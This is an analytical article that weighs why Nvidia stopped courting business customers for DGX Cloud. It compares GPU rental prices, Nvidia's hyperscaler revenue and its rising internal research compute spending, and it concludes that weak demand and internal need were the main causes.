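Nvidia has never said why it stopped seeking business customers for DGX Cloud, and at first it denied having stopped. The explanations come from unnamed insiders, analysts and journalists. One is that too few businesses wanted the service at its price, and another is that it made Nvidia a competitor of the cloud companies that buy its chips. Nvidia may also have needed the machines for its own engineers.

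### Weak demand at a high price

According to The Decoder, insiders said demand for DGX Cloud stayed low, partly because ordinary clouds were cheaper. This is plausible, because the cloud providers hosting DGX Cloud could offer the same chips to the same customers without Nvidia's markup.

At launch, an A100 cost about $6.34 an hour on DGX Cloud, against about $3.40 on Azure. Nvidia's software accounts for little of the $2.94 difference. NVIDIA's *Pricing*, an undated price list, puts a one-year subscription to AI Enterprise at $4,500 per GPU, or about 51 cents an hour. The other $2.43 had to cover Base Command, storage, support, the engineers' advice and Nvidia's profit. A company with no AI specialists might have found the help worth the money, but most of the early customers that Nvidia named had their own technical staff.

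GPU prices then fell. From June 1, 2025, AWS cut its on-demand rates by 33% for A100s, 44% for H100s and 25% for H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), according to AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). Mo's *AWS P5 H100 Pricing* and Spheron's *AWS H100 Pricing 2026* both put AWS's rate for an H100 at about $6.88 per GPU-hour. If that rate dates from the June cut, AWS had charged about $12.29 before it. Both pages advertise AI clouds that compete with AWS (GMI Cloud in Mo's case) and offer H100s for much less. A small provider called VALDI also offers them for much less, according to the undated *NVIDIA® H100 80GB SXM5*.

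| Service | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGX Cloud, March 2023 | A100 | $6.34 | one month |
| Azure, July 2023 | A100 | $3.40 | not stated |
| DGX Cloud on Azure's marketplace, undated | not stated | $3.37 | 12 months |
| AWS before June 2025 (implied) | H100 | $12.29 | none |
| AWS after the cut | H100 | $6.88 | none |
| Spheron, 2026 | H100 | $3.98 | none |
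| VALDI, undated | H100 | $2.63 | two years |
| GMI Cloud, undated | H100 | $2.00 | not stated |

After the cut, DGX Cloud's launch price for an A100 would almost have been enough to rent an H100, a newer and much faster chip, on AWS. Nvidia did offer discounts, but the Azure Marketplace listing that shows them is undated and doesn't specify the chip. If the offer was for A100s, as the launch price was, a customer who committed for a year paid roughly what Azure had charged in 2023. If it was for H100s, it was about half AWS's on-demand rate, and price can't have been much of an obstacle by then.

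AWS wrote in the same notice that demand for GPUs had outgrown the industry's supply, so businesses still wanted Nvidia's chips. If the insiders were right, businesses turned down Nvidia's own service at the price Nvidia charged.

They may have had other reasons too. Tom's Hardware reported that DGX Cloud didn't always fit well with the cloud tools businesses already used, and that Nvidia and the host shared responsibility for support. If a training job kept stalling, for example, the cause might be Nvidia's software or the host's network, and if it was the network, Nvidia's engineers might have to wait for the host to repair it. The Information's *Defending the Crown* (2025) also cites the difficulty of supporting a service on competitors' infrastructure, but it is an AI-generated summary of the outlet's reporting, so it isn't a separate source.

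Another explanation is that the cloud companies hosting DGX Cloud had improved their own AI services, which left Nvidia with less to add. *Nvidia Ruffles Tech Giants With Move Into Cloud Computing* (Fitch, 2025) quoted Roy Illsley, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, who thought hosting DGX Cloud had made sense for these companies while their own services were immature.

Not everyone thought the service was struggling. Fitch wrote in June 2025 that DGX Cloud was growing fast, and cited an estimate UBS analysts made at its launch that it could bring in more than $10 billion a year. But the growth figures in Fitch's article measure how much computing Nvidia agreed to rent, whether or not any customer used it. Around the time of Lepton's launch, Huang, then chief executive, expected Nvidia's cloud and software business to reach only $2 billion a year, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia’s (NVDA)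 New Cloud Market Push Puts Partners on Edge*. Bjorlin said DGX Cloud was fully booked, but Nvidia's own researchers could have made most of the bookings.

The reports of weak demand may all come from the same few insiders, because The Decoder, TechRadar and Tom's Hardware each drew on The Information.

### Conflict with Nvidia's biggest customers

Channel conflict is friction between a supplier and the companies that buy from it when both sell to the same end customers. Nvidia had a lot to lose from such friction. In the quarter to April 2026, it made $37.9 billion of its $75.2 billion data center revenue from "hyperscale" customers. That category only roughly matches the companies that might have objected to DGX Cloud, because it includes large consumer internet companies as well as public clouds, and leaves out AI clouds such as CoreWeave.

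Hyperscale sales were smaller when Nvidia was deciding what to do with DGX Cloud, but still far larger than its cloud business. They came to $17.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, a rate of about $70 billion a year. Losing 3% of them would have cost Nvidia about as much revenue as Huang hoped to earn from cloud and software together.

The hyperscalers also had alternatives to Nvidia's chips. AWS designs Trainium, Google designs TPUs and Microsoft designs Maia. In December 2025 TechRadar noted reports that OpenAI was discussing using Trainium and that Meta might get access to TPUs, which would bring AWS and Google chip customers who had relied on Nvidia.

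A hyperscaler that objected to DGX Cloud is much harder to find. AWS refused to host it in 2023, but in an interview carried by Cyprus Mail, AWS's Dave Brown publicly attributed the refusal to the company's own skill at building servers, not competition for customers. He also said AWS was considering AMD's MI300, a rival to Nvidia's chips, but didn't connect the two decisions. AWS agreed to host DGX Cloud that November, almost two years before the first report of Nvidia's retreat.

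Google is a weaker case because Fitch noted that it was not among the companies that joined Lepton in May 2025 but gave no reason. Oracle (2025) announced in June that it was one of the first hyperscalers to connect to Lepton.

The clearest objection came from Parasail, a much smaller GPU cloud company, which turned down Nvidia's invitation to join Lepton because it didn't want to lose control of its customers, according to TipRanks. More than a dozen others joined, partly because they feared losing business to competitors that did. This is direct evidence of channel conflict, but it concerns Lepton and the AI clouds, not DGX Cloud and the hyperscalers.

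TechRadar mentioned speculation inside Nvidia that Huang had been reluctant to expand the cloud business for fear of losing customers. This deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is still speculation. Tom's Hardware argued that keeping the hyperscalers dependent on Nvidia's chips was worth more than cloud revenue. That is a sensible inference from the sales figures, though the article cites no complaint from a hyperscaler to support it.

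In a note, a Structure Research analyst suggested a related motive, that Nvidia would rather spend on innovation than on data centers for a cloud of its own. Nvidia's later spending fits this explanation less well. By April 2026 the company had committed to large data center leases for its research, so it was willing to pay for buildings that its own engineers would use.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either. Nvidia's interests already conflicted with those of its customers when it launched DGX Cloud in 2023. The risk, at least, had grown since then. In the quarter to April 2025, hyperscale sales alone were more than twice Nvidia's entire revenue two years earlier. But in May 2025, four months before the first report of the retreat, Nvidia launched Lepton, which The Information described as encroaching on the business of CoreWeave and dozens of similar firms. Nvidia probably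 would not have done that if it had been anxious to avoid competing with any of its customers. It might still have been more careful with the hyperscalers than with the AI clouds, which had fewer alternatives to its chips.

### Nvidia's own need for computing

Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose 112%, and pay and benefits rose 31%. In the filing that reported these figures, Nvidia said it would use its cloud agreements "primarily" for research and development. Six months earlier, it had named DGX Cloud offerings alongside research.

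According to Peddie, Kress said the agreements support work on chip design, Nemotron and two other open models: Cosmos, which simulates the physical world, and GR00T, which is for humanoid robots. Such work uses a great deal of computing whether or not Nvidia has any cloud customers.

Part of the 112% increase may be a result of the retreat rather than its cause, because when Nvidia moves a rented server from customers to its own engineers, the rent counts as research spending. But at least some of the internal need came before the retreat. Compute and infrastructure spending was already growing by 68% a year in the quarter to July 2025, before the first report of the retreat, and Nvidia was signing new cloud agreements for research at the time.

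That leaves open whether the engineers displaced customers or took machines that nobody else wanted. Suppose Nvidia had rented 1,000 servers for customers and 400 stood idle. Its engineers could use 300 of the idle servers without affecting customers, but if they needed 700, Nvidia would have to turn customers away or rent more servers.

Nvidia rented more. Its commitments roughly doubled to $26 billion in the autumn of 2025, if the earlier press figure was right, so its engineers needed far more than leftovers. (Some idle machines may also have been the wrong kind. The servers that Nvidia leased for customers in 2023 held A100s and H100s, and engineers who test new systems need newer chips.)

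The same growth makes it doubtful that Nvidia's own engineers forced customers out. If Nvidia could find that much extra computing capacity for research, it could probably have found some for businesses too. None of the reports describes a business that Nvidia turned away for lack of machines.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the evidence that would decide between the explanations is private.

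| Observation | How it would help | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer servers standing idle in mid-2025 | Many would point to weak demand, few to strong sales or heavy internal use | Bjorlin said the service was fully booked but did not separate customers from researchers |
| Discounts or waiting lists for businesses | Discounts would suggest weak demand; waiting lists would suggest that engineers displaced customers | An undated listing has a price 47% below the launch price, for a one-year commitment |
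| A hyperscaler linking its chip orders to DGX Cloud | This would be direct evidence of channel conflict | No public evidence |
| New rental agreements after the retreat | Weak demand alone would lead to fewer; internal need would lead to more | Commitments rose from $26 billion in October 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026 |

The last row rules out weak demand as a complete explanation, because a company that had only failed to find customers would have let its leases expire. Channel conflict doesn't explain the new leases either, because Nvidia could have stopped competing with the cloud providers that host it without renting more from them. Only Nvidia's own need for computing capacity explains the growth in commitments, but it doesn't explain why the sales effort shrank, since Nvidia could have rented enough for both itself and its customers.

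Shih wrote in September 2025 that the change was "not a simple question of demand", and the explanations are more convincing in combination. Suppose Nvidia had leased a GPU for several years at $3 an hour and could rent it to a business for $5. Giving that GPU to its own engineers would mean giving up a margin of $2 an hour. If competition then pushed the price down to $3.20, the margin would be only 20 cents, which might not cover the cost of supporting the customer. The actual rents are secret, but falling prices would have made internal use more attractive even if the engineers' needs had stayed the same, and those needs were growing quickly.

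Weak demand and Nvidia's own need for computing capacity are therefore the most likely main causes, though the evidence for internal need is stronger. Channel conflict may also have contributed indirectly, even if no hyperscaler ever complained. To win many more business customers, Nvidia would probably have had to undercut the companies that housed its servers and bought its chips.
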